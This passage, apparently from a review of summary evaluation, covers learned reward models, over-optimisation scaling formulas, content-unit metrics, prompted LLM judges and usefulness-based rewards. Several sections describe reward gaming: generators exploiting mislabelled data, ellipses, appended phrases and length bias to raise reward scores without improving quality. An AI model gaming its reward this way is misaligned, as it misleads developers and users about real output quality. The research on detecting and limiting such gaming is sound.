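"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" includes samples from a summariser with a drift of 250, and describes them as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies but still conveying the rough gist of the post. The evaluator therefore apparently still rewarded staying on topic to some extent, even though it no longer penalised excessive length and bad style. But conveying the rough gist is a weak test of content, and nobody checked which facts survived.

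ROUGE is a worse optimisation target than a learned evaluator. When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE to choose among up to 2,048 drafts, human approval peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with their reward models. Too much optimisation against either measure still lowers human approval.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes this rise and fall with a formula. Since collecting human judgements at every stage would be expensive, a separate "gold" reward model stands in for people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for reinforcement learning as

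G(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where G is the gain in the gold score, d is the square root of the drift, and a and b depend on the size of the trained reward model and the amount of data it learned from. The gain is highest when log d = a/b − 1. It disappears when d is about 2.7 times as large as at the peak, which means about 7.4 times the drift. If summaries were best at a drift of 20, for example, they would be no better than the starting model's at 148, and worse beyond that. The constants have to come from experiments, so the formula cannot tell a developer in advance where the peak is.

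It is unclear whether more capable summarisers find more loopholes in the evaluator. In the 2022 experiments, larger models gained less from training but over-optimised about as much as smaller ones. However, *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on tasks such as traffic control in which more capable systems exploited a faulty reward more.

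### How a small error takes over

Pang and colleagues describe three ways bad text can earn a high reward. Raters may make the same mistake repeatedly, a harmless feature may accompany good text in the training data by chance, or the data may contain no examples of some kind of text. All three could affect summary evaluators. Raters may favour length, good summaries of news may tend to use the article's opening sentences, and the training data would not normally include summaries that only praise themselves.

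Pang and colleagues used Sudoku to show how severe the first problem can be, because a program can check every answer. A model received the first part of a completed grid and had to write the rest. The researchers trained a reward model on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid, but deliberately mislabelled 500 invalid grids as valid. Those 500 were the only grids in the data that ended in the digit 7.

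The reward model was 99.3% accurate on new grids of the same kind. But when Pang and colleagues trained the text generator on its scores, about 85% of the outputs ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. Errors in one of every 2,000 training examples caused this failure, and an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed them.

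They also found a natural example in machine translation. A reward model trained on experts' marks for individual words gave an ellipsis ("...") almost full marks, and the share of translations containing one rose above three quarters during training. The same could happen with summaries. The smaller reward model of Stiennon and colleagues had a similar weakness, as it usually gave a human summary a higher score when someone added "What should I do?"

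Even reward models trained on the same data can encourage different summaries. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes on the Reddit comparisons. Models of the same size differed only in random choices made during pretraining or during training on the comparisons. The 25 largest models agreed with labellers 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

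When two reward models with different early training each chose the best of 16 drafts, they picked different ones more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as a summariser was trained against one of them. The labels used to train the reward models evidently left open much of what they should reward. If both had learned the same standard of importance, they would probably have agreed more often, unless many of the drafts were almost equally good.

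### Training on length alone

A direct way to find out how much a reward model contributes is to replace it with a much cruder one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Long Way to Go*, using a reward based only on length. Their three tasks were answering general questions, answering technical questions from Stack Exchange, and replying in conversations, so they did not test summarisation.

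The reward was 1 − |length ÷ target − 1|, so an answer of exactly the target length scored 1 and an empty one scored 0. The targets were 156 tokens for general questions, 250 for technical ones and 120 for conversations. Singhal and colleagues kept the penalty for drift. They then used language models that simulate human raters to compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement.

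| Training or selection | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length alone, no penalty for drift | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| No training, longest of 8 answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward reproduced three quarters of the learned reward model's improvement on general questions (6 points of 8) and slightly exceeded it on the other two tasks. The simulated raters may favour longer answers, so people might see a larger difference between the two rewards. But length alone cannot fully explain the scores, because for general questions and conversations, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training on length did, yet scored worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty prevented repetition and pushed the model towards more descriptive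 answers.

They also divided the answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the learned reward rose within each group. On general questions, only 2% of the total increase occurred within groups, and the rest came from a shift to longer answers. The within-group share was 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions, where the answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

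In the training data, the longer answer was preferred in only 56% to 63% of pairs. (The preferences came from human raters for general questions and from upvotes for technical questions, while an automatic procedure produced the better and worse replies for conversations.) However, the reward models' scores for different answers to the same question correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Assuming normal distributions, this roughly means that the longer answer would score higher in about 69% to 76% of pairs.

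When the same summariser wrote both summaries in a pair, the summary reward model of Stiennon and colleagues chose the longer one only about 60% of the time. It therefore probably depended less on length than the reward models Singhal and colleagues studied, though the narrow range of lengths in the Reddit data may explain some of the difference. Their results are a good reason to run the length-only test on summaries, but they do not show what the outcome would be.

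### Whether longer summaries cover more

Defenders of learned rewards can reply that longer summaries are often better because they contain more of what matters. This is plausible for the Reddit summaries, which had a limit of 48 tokens. In RoSE, the system with the longest news summaries included more of the reference's facts than the one with the shortest. But its coverage was only about 0.36 percentage points higher for each extra word, compared with an average of 0.64 points per word in the shorter summaries.

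Raters do not reward length alone. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, a person forgot to give a work schedule to a new boss. The first three sentences of the post, used as a summary, described the person's age and jobs in 51 words and scored 4 out of 7 for coverage. The trained model's 33-word summary reported the mistake and the request for help, and scored 6.

To correct for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts labellers' choices from which summarisers wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting this logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference for summaries of equal length. They estimated that length explains about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser and the same-sized model trained only by imitation.

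If the regression is right, length alone cannot explain the remaining two thirds. They may reflect better content selection, greater accuracy or a more appealing style. The third explained by length is not necessarily a bias, because the correction also removes credit for any important facts that the extra words added. In the bridge example, the regression would adjust equally for an added sentence about the repairs and an equally long one about the bridge's opening, although only the first adds a heavily weighted fact.

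In the news results, the effect of length on scores is hard to separate from the effect of quality. Labellers gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7 for overall quality and the human-written reference summaries 5.54, but the three sentences were about 50% longer. A regression estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at the references' length, so length would account for about 80% of the gap.

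But Stiennon and colleagues also read the 20 comparisons (out of 143) in which labellers had favoured the article's opening sentences over the reference summary by at least three points. Of these 20 references, 13 omitted a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. Removing these cases would raise the references' relative score by about 0.5 points. Removing the worst cases would raise it whatever the cause, but omissions were clearly part of the problem. Much of the regression's estimated length effect may therefore be due to missing content.

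A regression also requires an assumption about how length affects ratings. The regression for the Reddit summaries used the same effect for every summariser. For news, Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each summariser. An extra 100 characters went with 0.87 more points for the feedback-trained summariser, but only 0.38 more for the one trained by imitation. The feedback-trained summariser scored 0.84 points higher and wrote 48 more characters on average. Length would explain half of this advantage at the first rate and about a fifth at the second.

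Scores corrected for length can still be sensitive to it. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that one model's length-controlled win rate on a popular chatbot leaderboard varied from 23% to 29% when only the requested answer length changed. To settle whether training improves content selection, researchers would need to count the weighted content units in summaries of the same length from before and after training. Stiennon and colleagues' coverage ratings are suggestive, but they cannot replace such a count.

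### Recent summarisers trained on automatic scores

Newer training methods often specify content more explicitly. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the topics of each source document and of the summary. A second model converts each topic into a vector to measure how similar two topics are. The reward is high if every source topic has a close match in the summary and every summary topic has a close match in the source.

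This reward is not fitted to human ratings, so it avoids raters' preference for length, but length still became a problem. In early trials, some summaries reached five times the target length. Li and colleagues added a second reward,

exp(−|target length − actual length| ÷ target length)

which is 1 at the target length, 0.37 at twice the target and 0.02 at five times. Counting tokens kept summaries much closer to the target than counting sentences did. The topic reward treats every listed topic as equally important, so it depends on the language model to list only topics that matter.

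A reward can also narrow the content without making summaries longer. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to summarise several sources of information about a user. One version of its reward was the probability that another model, given the summary, assigned to the correct prediction about the user. The summaries came to focus on the user's activities and included little from the other sources, because details that barely affected the prediction added almost nothing to the reward. This reward does measure importance, but only for one prediction task, so a reader with other questions would miss the omitted details.

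Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, trained summarisers on separate scores for completeness and conciseness. Because a short summary cannot include everything, they treat the two as a trade-off and let the user request more of either. This means a summariser cannot improve both scores just by adding words. But their main measures of success use the same kind of scores as the training, so part of a gain could still come from the summariser learning to exploit errors in the scores.

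### Remedies and their measured effects

Singhal and colleagues tested the widest range of remedies for length, again on tasks other than summarisation. The table shows the average answer length in tokens and how often simulated raters preferred the answers to those from standard training on the learned reward. A dash means there was no usable result, in some cases because training failed to raise the reward.

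| Training | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Standard training | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| Drift penalty three times as strong | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Penalty for length | – | – | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Comparisons balanced by length | – | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
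| Extra pairs with an answer to the wrong question | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |

No remedy worked on every task. Balancing the comparisons, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, produced shorter and better answers to technical questions. For conversations, it only reduced the correlation between the reward model's scores and length from 0.67 to 0.62. On general questions, balancing left the reward model only slightly more accurate than guessing.

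The extra pairs teach the reward models to prefer even a poor answer to the right question over a good answer to a different one. Adding them lowered the correlation between reward and length on all three tasks without making the reward models less accurate. Similar pairs for summaries would match a poor summary of an article with a good summary of another article. A model could choose correctly by matching topics, as it could with UniEval's training examples, so these pairs would not necessarily teach it which facts matter within an article.

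A stronger drift penalty limits the damage, but may do so mainly by limiting the training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given amount of drift. The penalty also does not directly correct the reward. Pang and colleagues found that in some of their examples even a strong penalty failed to remove the unwanted pattern.

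Another remedy is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five by taking the mean score, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement. These combinations were more reliable than single models, especially when the five differed in their pretraining. A larger reward model and a prompted language model, rather than people, judged the results.

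Even so, summarisers trained for quality on the combined reward wrote summaries that were too long, while those trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short. Rewarding consistency alone favours short summaries because they have fewer chances to be wrong and the reward does not penalise omissions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. As more reward models are combined, the result approaches what their average rewards, so any bias they share remains.

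Developers can also train the text generator directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). But Singhal and colleagues found that DPO also lengthened answers on all three tasks, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on general questions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained with such methods learn similar shortcuts when training continues for longer. The preference for length can evidently come from the comparisons themselves.

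Adding a length penalty to DPO helps only partly. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an earlier study in which the penalty shortened outputs, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the trained model's implied reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction changed the balance between drift and approval but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

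More human comparisons should help as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a revised formula that also accounts for the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments, although the labels came from a large reward model rather than people. However, if the labels consistently favour length, more of them would teach the reward model that preference more reliably.

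Stiennon and colleagues repeatedly collected comparisons of their newest summaries and retrained the reward model on all the data. The new comparisons should expose errors that earlier summaries did not contain. The final summariser was clearly good, but the later reward models also benefited from more and cleaner data and better training settings, so the results do not show how much the new comparisons contributed.

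## Comparisons with content-unit metrics and prompted language models

An evaluator trained on ratings has to infer what content matters from many scores. Some alternatives skip this step, but they still need a standard of importance. Content-unit metrics take it from reference summaries by extracting facts and checking which ones a new summary contains. Prompted language models evaluate a summary using written instructions. Other methods measure how well a model can perform a task using the summary.

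### Automated content units

Zhang and Bansal (2021), in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, automated the pyramid method in two stages. Lite²Pyramid keeps the content units that people wrote, but an entailment model checks whether a summary contains them. Lite³Pyramid also extracts the units automatically. A program finds each verb in the reference, then joins the subject and verb to each later phrase in turn. From "The council is closing the bridge for two years", it would produce "The council is closing the bridge" and "The council is closing for two years". The score is the average probability that a unit is present:

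Lite³Pyramid = (1 ÷ M) · Σ p(unit j is present in the summary)

where M is the number of units and the entailment model supplies p. This model also learned from human labels, but they recorded only whether a fact was present, which leaves little room for raters' taste in style or length.

The formula has no weights, but Zhang and Bansal take units from every reference and keep the duplicates. A fact in all four references therefore counts about four times. In the bridge example, the pyramid's weights add up to 24. If the units are extracted and checked accurately, the closure summary would score 7 ÷ 24 = 0.29 and the history summary 2 ÷ 24 = 0.08.

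The table shows summary-level Pearson correlations with human content-unit scores. PyrXSum is Zhang and Bansal's own collection of very short news summaries.

| Metric | TAC 2008 | TAC 2009 | REALSumm | PyrXSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| S³, trained on pyramid scores | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Lite³Pyramid | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Lite²Pyramid | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

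Lite³Pyramid beat S³ on three of the four datasets, including the two TAC collections that S³ was designed and trained on. However, its entailment model had been trained on presence labels from other articles in the same dataset. When Zhang and Bansal trained the entailment model on TAC 2008 alone, Lite³Pyramid still beat S³ on TAC 2009 (0.78 against 0.75) but scored about the same on REALSumm (0.53 against 0.54) and PyrXSum (0.56 against 0.57).

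PyrXSum is difficult because its references contain many facts but few verbs. For example, one sentence says that the Netherlands midfielder Wesley Sneijder has joined the French club Nice on a free transfer. People split it into five units, including his position and nationality, while the program found only two.

Nawrath and colleagues had GPT-4 write the content units. On PyrXSum, these units gave a summary-level correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.46 for verb-based units, 0.37 for whole sentences and 0.70 for human units. On the much longer summaries of TAC 2009, GPT-4's units did no better than whole sentences (0.71 against 0.73). For ranking systems, whole sentences reached a correlation of at least 0.93 on all three datasets. Good units therefore help most in comparing individual short summaries.

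The human units have an advantage in this test because the scores the metrics are meant to predict come from the same units. This may be why GPT-4's units did worse even though annotators found them about as well written and accurate.

These results suggest that checking which facts a summary contains measures content better than combining word-overlap scores, at least when suitable presence labels are available. They don't show that Lite³Pyramid measures importance better than S³. Both take importance from the references, so neither can detect when a reference leaves out the main point.

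### Key facts and overall grades

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, use a prompted language model for the same kind of check. The model receives a list of key facts, which are much like content units, and reports which summary sentences convey each one. Two scores follow:

completeness = key facts found in the summary ÷ all key facts

conciseness = sentences that convey a key fact ÷ all sentences

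Suppose the key facts for the bridge article are the closure and the two years of repairs. A four-sentence summary that includes both, plus the opening date and the builder, would score 100% for completeness and 50% for conciseness. A summary that reported only the closure would score 50% for completeness, but so would one that reported only the length of the repairs.

Song and colleagues compared FineSurE with other evaluators on REALSumm. G-Eval prompts GPT-4 to grade the whole summary, and FineSurE used GPT-4 too.

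| Evaluator | Completeness of individual summaries (Pearson) | Completeness of systems (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| G-Eval | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| FineSurE, key facts from GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| FineSurE, key facts from people | 0.69 | 0.95 |

The comparison is unfair to UniEval, because it has no completeness score and Song and colleagues used its coherence score instead. They compared its relevance score with conciseness and found a correlation of 0.09 for individual summaries and −0.18 for systems. Relevance and conciseness are different qualities, but a good relevance score should have been higher for summaries made up mostly of key facts.

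The comparison with G-Eval had a similar problem at first, because Song and colleagues also used its coherence score. Even after they rewrote its prompts to measure completeness and gave it the key facts, FineSurE agreed better with people. Checking facts one at a time therefore seems to help beyond just providing the list.

FineSurE's scores depend on who chose the key facts. In the test that used GPT-4's list, GPT-4 extracted the key facts from the human reference, so a person had already selected the content. Liu, Ding and Henao, who train summarisers on FineSurE's scores, note that a language model can supply the key facts when people have not. If the model extracts them from the source instead of a reference, it also selects the content.

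### Trained evaluators against prompted models

The SEAHORSE ratings allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can give a language model the same questions that raters answered. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) did this for attribution. The evaluator trained on SEAHORSE ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with the raters' answers, while the prompted models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached at most 0.50.

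This result is not evidence about importance. The history summary of the bridge article deserves full marks for attribution, since everything in it comes from the article.

Even for attribution, the gap may overstate the difference in judgement. The 0.59 matches the published result for the full test set, but Gehrmann ran the prompted models on 7,793 of its 18,330 examples. The prompted models also had to answer yes or no, whereas the trained evaluator can output a probability that reflects how doubtful a case is. The best prompted model matched the rater's answer 73.9% of the time, about as often as two raters agreed with each other (73%).

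The trained evaluator's correlation with the main-ideas ratings was 0.50. Simple baselines do much worse. *LCFO* (2024) reports that ROUGE-L, computed against a human reference, had Spearman correlations of 0.16 to 0.25 with the main-ideas ratings on three English parts of SEAHORSE. In one of the news collections, summary length did almost as well as ROUGE-L (0.20 against 0.23).

In *SteerEval*, Casola, Shim and colleagues (2026) put all six SEAHORSE questions to open language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Shifting the models' internal representations along the direction that separates English text from text in other languages helped slightly, and the best shifts were generally away from English. Averaged over the six questions, no prompted model's correlation exceeded 0.30 in any of the five languages tested, while the trained evaluators' published results average 0.57. The translation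 evaluator COMET reached 0.25 to 0.38 without such a shift, but it used a reference and was tested on fewer summaries.

These averages combine scores for main ideas with scores for qualities such as grammar and repetition, and the models were small. They make it likely that a model trained on ratings predicts such ratings better than a small prompted model does, but they don't show how well a leading language model would judge main ideas.

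A newer comparison comes closer to content selection. In *DUALVIEW*, Su, Li and Lease (2026) trained a small predictor on the internal representations of Gemma 4 31B, an open language model that they left unchanged. The labels came from the benchmark of Min and colleagues, which scores completeness, conciseness and faithfulness. The predictor's Pearson correlation with the labels averaged 0.73 across the three. Prompting Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, gave an average of 0.63, and adding four worked examples to the prompt made no difference.

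Two of the three labels measure content selection through key facts, so this is better evidence than the attribution test. But the predictor had trained on the same benchmark, so it could have relied partly on recognising weak summarisers, as could the SEAHORSE evaluators. Min and colleagues report that only 8% of the sentences mT5 wrote about medical papers contained a key fact, compared with 81% for BART, another small summariser.

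### What language models treat as important

Without a reference or a list of key facts, a prompted model must use its own standard of importance. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) compared this standard with that of human experts.

In one study, 13 language models summarised documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The researchers assumed that a model drops the least important content first. They then drew up questions that each type of document usually answers, such as which treatment a clinical trial tested. To measure how much of an answer survived in a summary, they split the answer into short claims and used an entailment model to check each claim against the summary. Finally, 18 experts and the models rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5.

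| Comparison | Average over models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model's ratings and experts' ratings | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Content of the model's summaries and experts' ratings | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Model's ratings and content of its own summaries | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Trienes and colleagues describe the agreement with people as weak to moderate, but the experts also disagreed with each other. The correlation between experts averaged 0.37 across the four kinds of text. It was 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for clinical trials, 0.26 for surveys of earlier work in computational linguistics papers and 0.16 for discussions in astrophysics papers. If the figures for models are also averages over pairs of raters, as the study's method suggests, GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts at least as well as the experts matched one another.

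The models' summaries matched human ratings of importance less well than the models' own ratings did. A model may therefore judge importance differently when asked to grade it than when writing a summary. For clinical trials, for example, all three physicians gave the statistical results the top rating of 5, because doctors look for them first. The models' ratings averaged 4.0, but the content of their summaries corresponded to only 2.5 on the same scale.

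Some of the disagreement comes from what readers already know. For the astrophysics papers, the summaries gave a lot of space to the broader context of the research (4.6), while experts rated it 2.4 on average. Two of the five experts gave it a 1, and one reason was that an expert could fill in the context. This fits Peyrard's view that information is less important when the reader already has it. A prompt could tell the model who the reader is, which a single rating on a general scale cannot do.

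Models from different companies chose broadly similar content and may share the same mistakes, so agreement among several prompted judges is weak evidence that they are right. In Gehrmann's attribution test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 89% of the time, far more often than two people did.

The salience study is a limited test of evaluators. It covers technical texts and models from 2024 or earlier, and it measures the importance of types of information rather than of particular facts in a document. It also did not have the models score summaries, and a model could rate trial results as important but still fail to detect that a summary had left them out.

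### Scoring a summary by its use

Summaries can also be judged by whether they can replace their source. *COSMIC* (2024) scores summaries by how much information they keep for later tasks, and uses such tasks to check the SEAHORSE evaluators. The main-ideas evaluator's scores correlated with performance on several classification tasks at 0.33 to 0.60, so they are somewhat related to usefulness, even though the evaluator was trained on people's opinions of summaries.

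Two papers from November 2026 use a summary's usefulness as a reward. Both concern summaries that help a language model continue a long task once its earlier work is too long to keep.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, reward a summary if another model can use it to rebuild hidden parts of the original. They divide the history of a task into blocks of about 512 tokens and hide half of them at random. A second model, which does not change during training, tries to restore the missing blocks from the summary and the remaining text. A language model then judges what share of each block it recovered (recall, r) and what share of its attempt was correct (precision, p). The reward is

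R = average of (r + p) over the hidden blocks − λ · (summary length ÷ maximum length)

If recall is 0.6, precision is 0.8 and the summary uses half the allowed length, the reward with λ = 0.1 is 1.4 − 0.05 = 1.35.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the same small summariser on a language model's direct judgement of summary quality. Only the reward differed between the two training runs, so the study is a useful comparison with a prompted evaluator. The table shows how well other models did when they worked from the summaries.

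| What the model worked from | Web research | Software repairs | Questions about past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Summaries, no training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Summaries trained on judged quality | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Summaries trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The reconstruction reward did best among the summaries on all three tests. Judged quality did better on questions about past conversations where a fact had changed over time (0.71 against 0.43), but worse on the other question types.

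Because this reward hides blocks at random, every part of the history counts as worth preserving. A long passage about the bridge's builder would count for more than one sentence about the closure. The reward gives less credit for anything the second model could predict, much as Peyrard's formula discounts what a reader already knows. But a trivial detail can be hard to predict, and a person who wanted the news would not want it in the summary.

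Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, reward a summary for preserving how a language model would continue its work. The model, called the solver, works on a problem for 4,096 tokens, and Cao and Xie record eight ways it might continue. A summariser then condenses all but the last 128 tokens. The reward depends on how likely the same continuations remain when the solver has only the summary and those last tokens.

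For each token of a continuation, let Δ be the logarithm of its probability given the summary minus the logarithm of its probability given the full history. The reward for one continuation is

R = Σ w · min(Δ, 0) ÷ Σ w

The weight w is large where the full history predicts the token much better than an equally long copy of the most recent text does. This stops the summariser from copying the end. The best possible reward is 0, and a summary that reaches its length limit receives a penalty.

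Suppose a continuation has two tokens. The first has a probability of 0.8 given the full history, 0.2 given only the recent text and 0.6 given the summary. Its weight is log(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 and its Δ is log(0.6 ÷ 0.8) = −0.29. The corresponding probabilities for the second are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.9, so its weight is 0.69 and its Δ is 0. The reward is 1.39 × (−0.29) ÷ 2.08 = −0.19. All of the loss comes from information needed for the first token.

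Cao and Xie tested the method on competition mathematics and logic puzzles. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the trained summariser improved the solver's accuracy in all nine settings, by up to 12 percentage points over an untrained summariser. It also kept more of the information that a program could identify in the original reasoning. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the share of this information kept rose from 33% to 57%.

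Length does not explain these gains. In one comparison on mathematics, the solver's accuracy was 55.3% with the untrained summariser and 59.3% with the trained one. When Cao and Xie trained a summariser on the length penalty alone, accuracy fell to 48.1%. With a much larger limit of 128,000 tokens, however, the trained summariser's advantage disappeared in one mathematics setting, perhaps because the solver had enough tokens to work out the missing information again.

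A simpler experiment shows what content this reward favours. The solver had to answer 64 multiplication problems in order, with regular summaries of its progress, so it needed to know where it was in the list. Training with this reward raised the share of summaries that stated which problems were finished from 52% to 90%, and the share of correct answers rose from 73% to 82%.

Here, the importance of a piece of content depends on what the solver has to do next. This standard is more selective than the reconstruction reward, but it may not suit a human reader, and neither paper tested its summaries on people. In the bridge article, the closure would be important for a solver that plans routes, while the builder would be more important for one that answers questions about local history.
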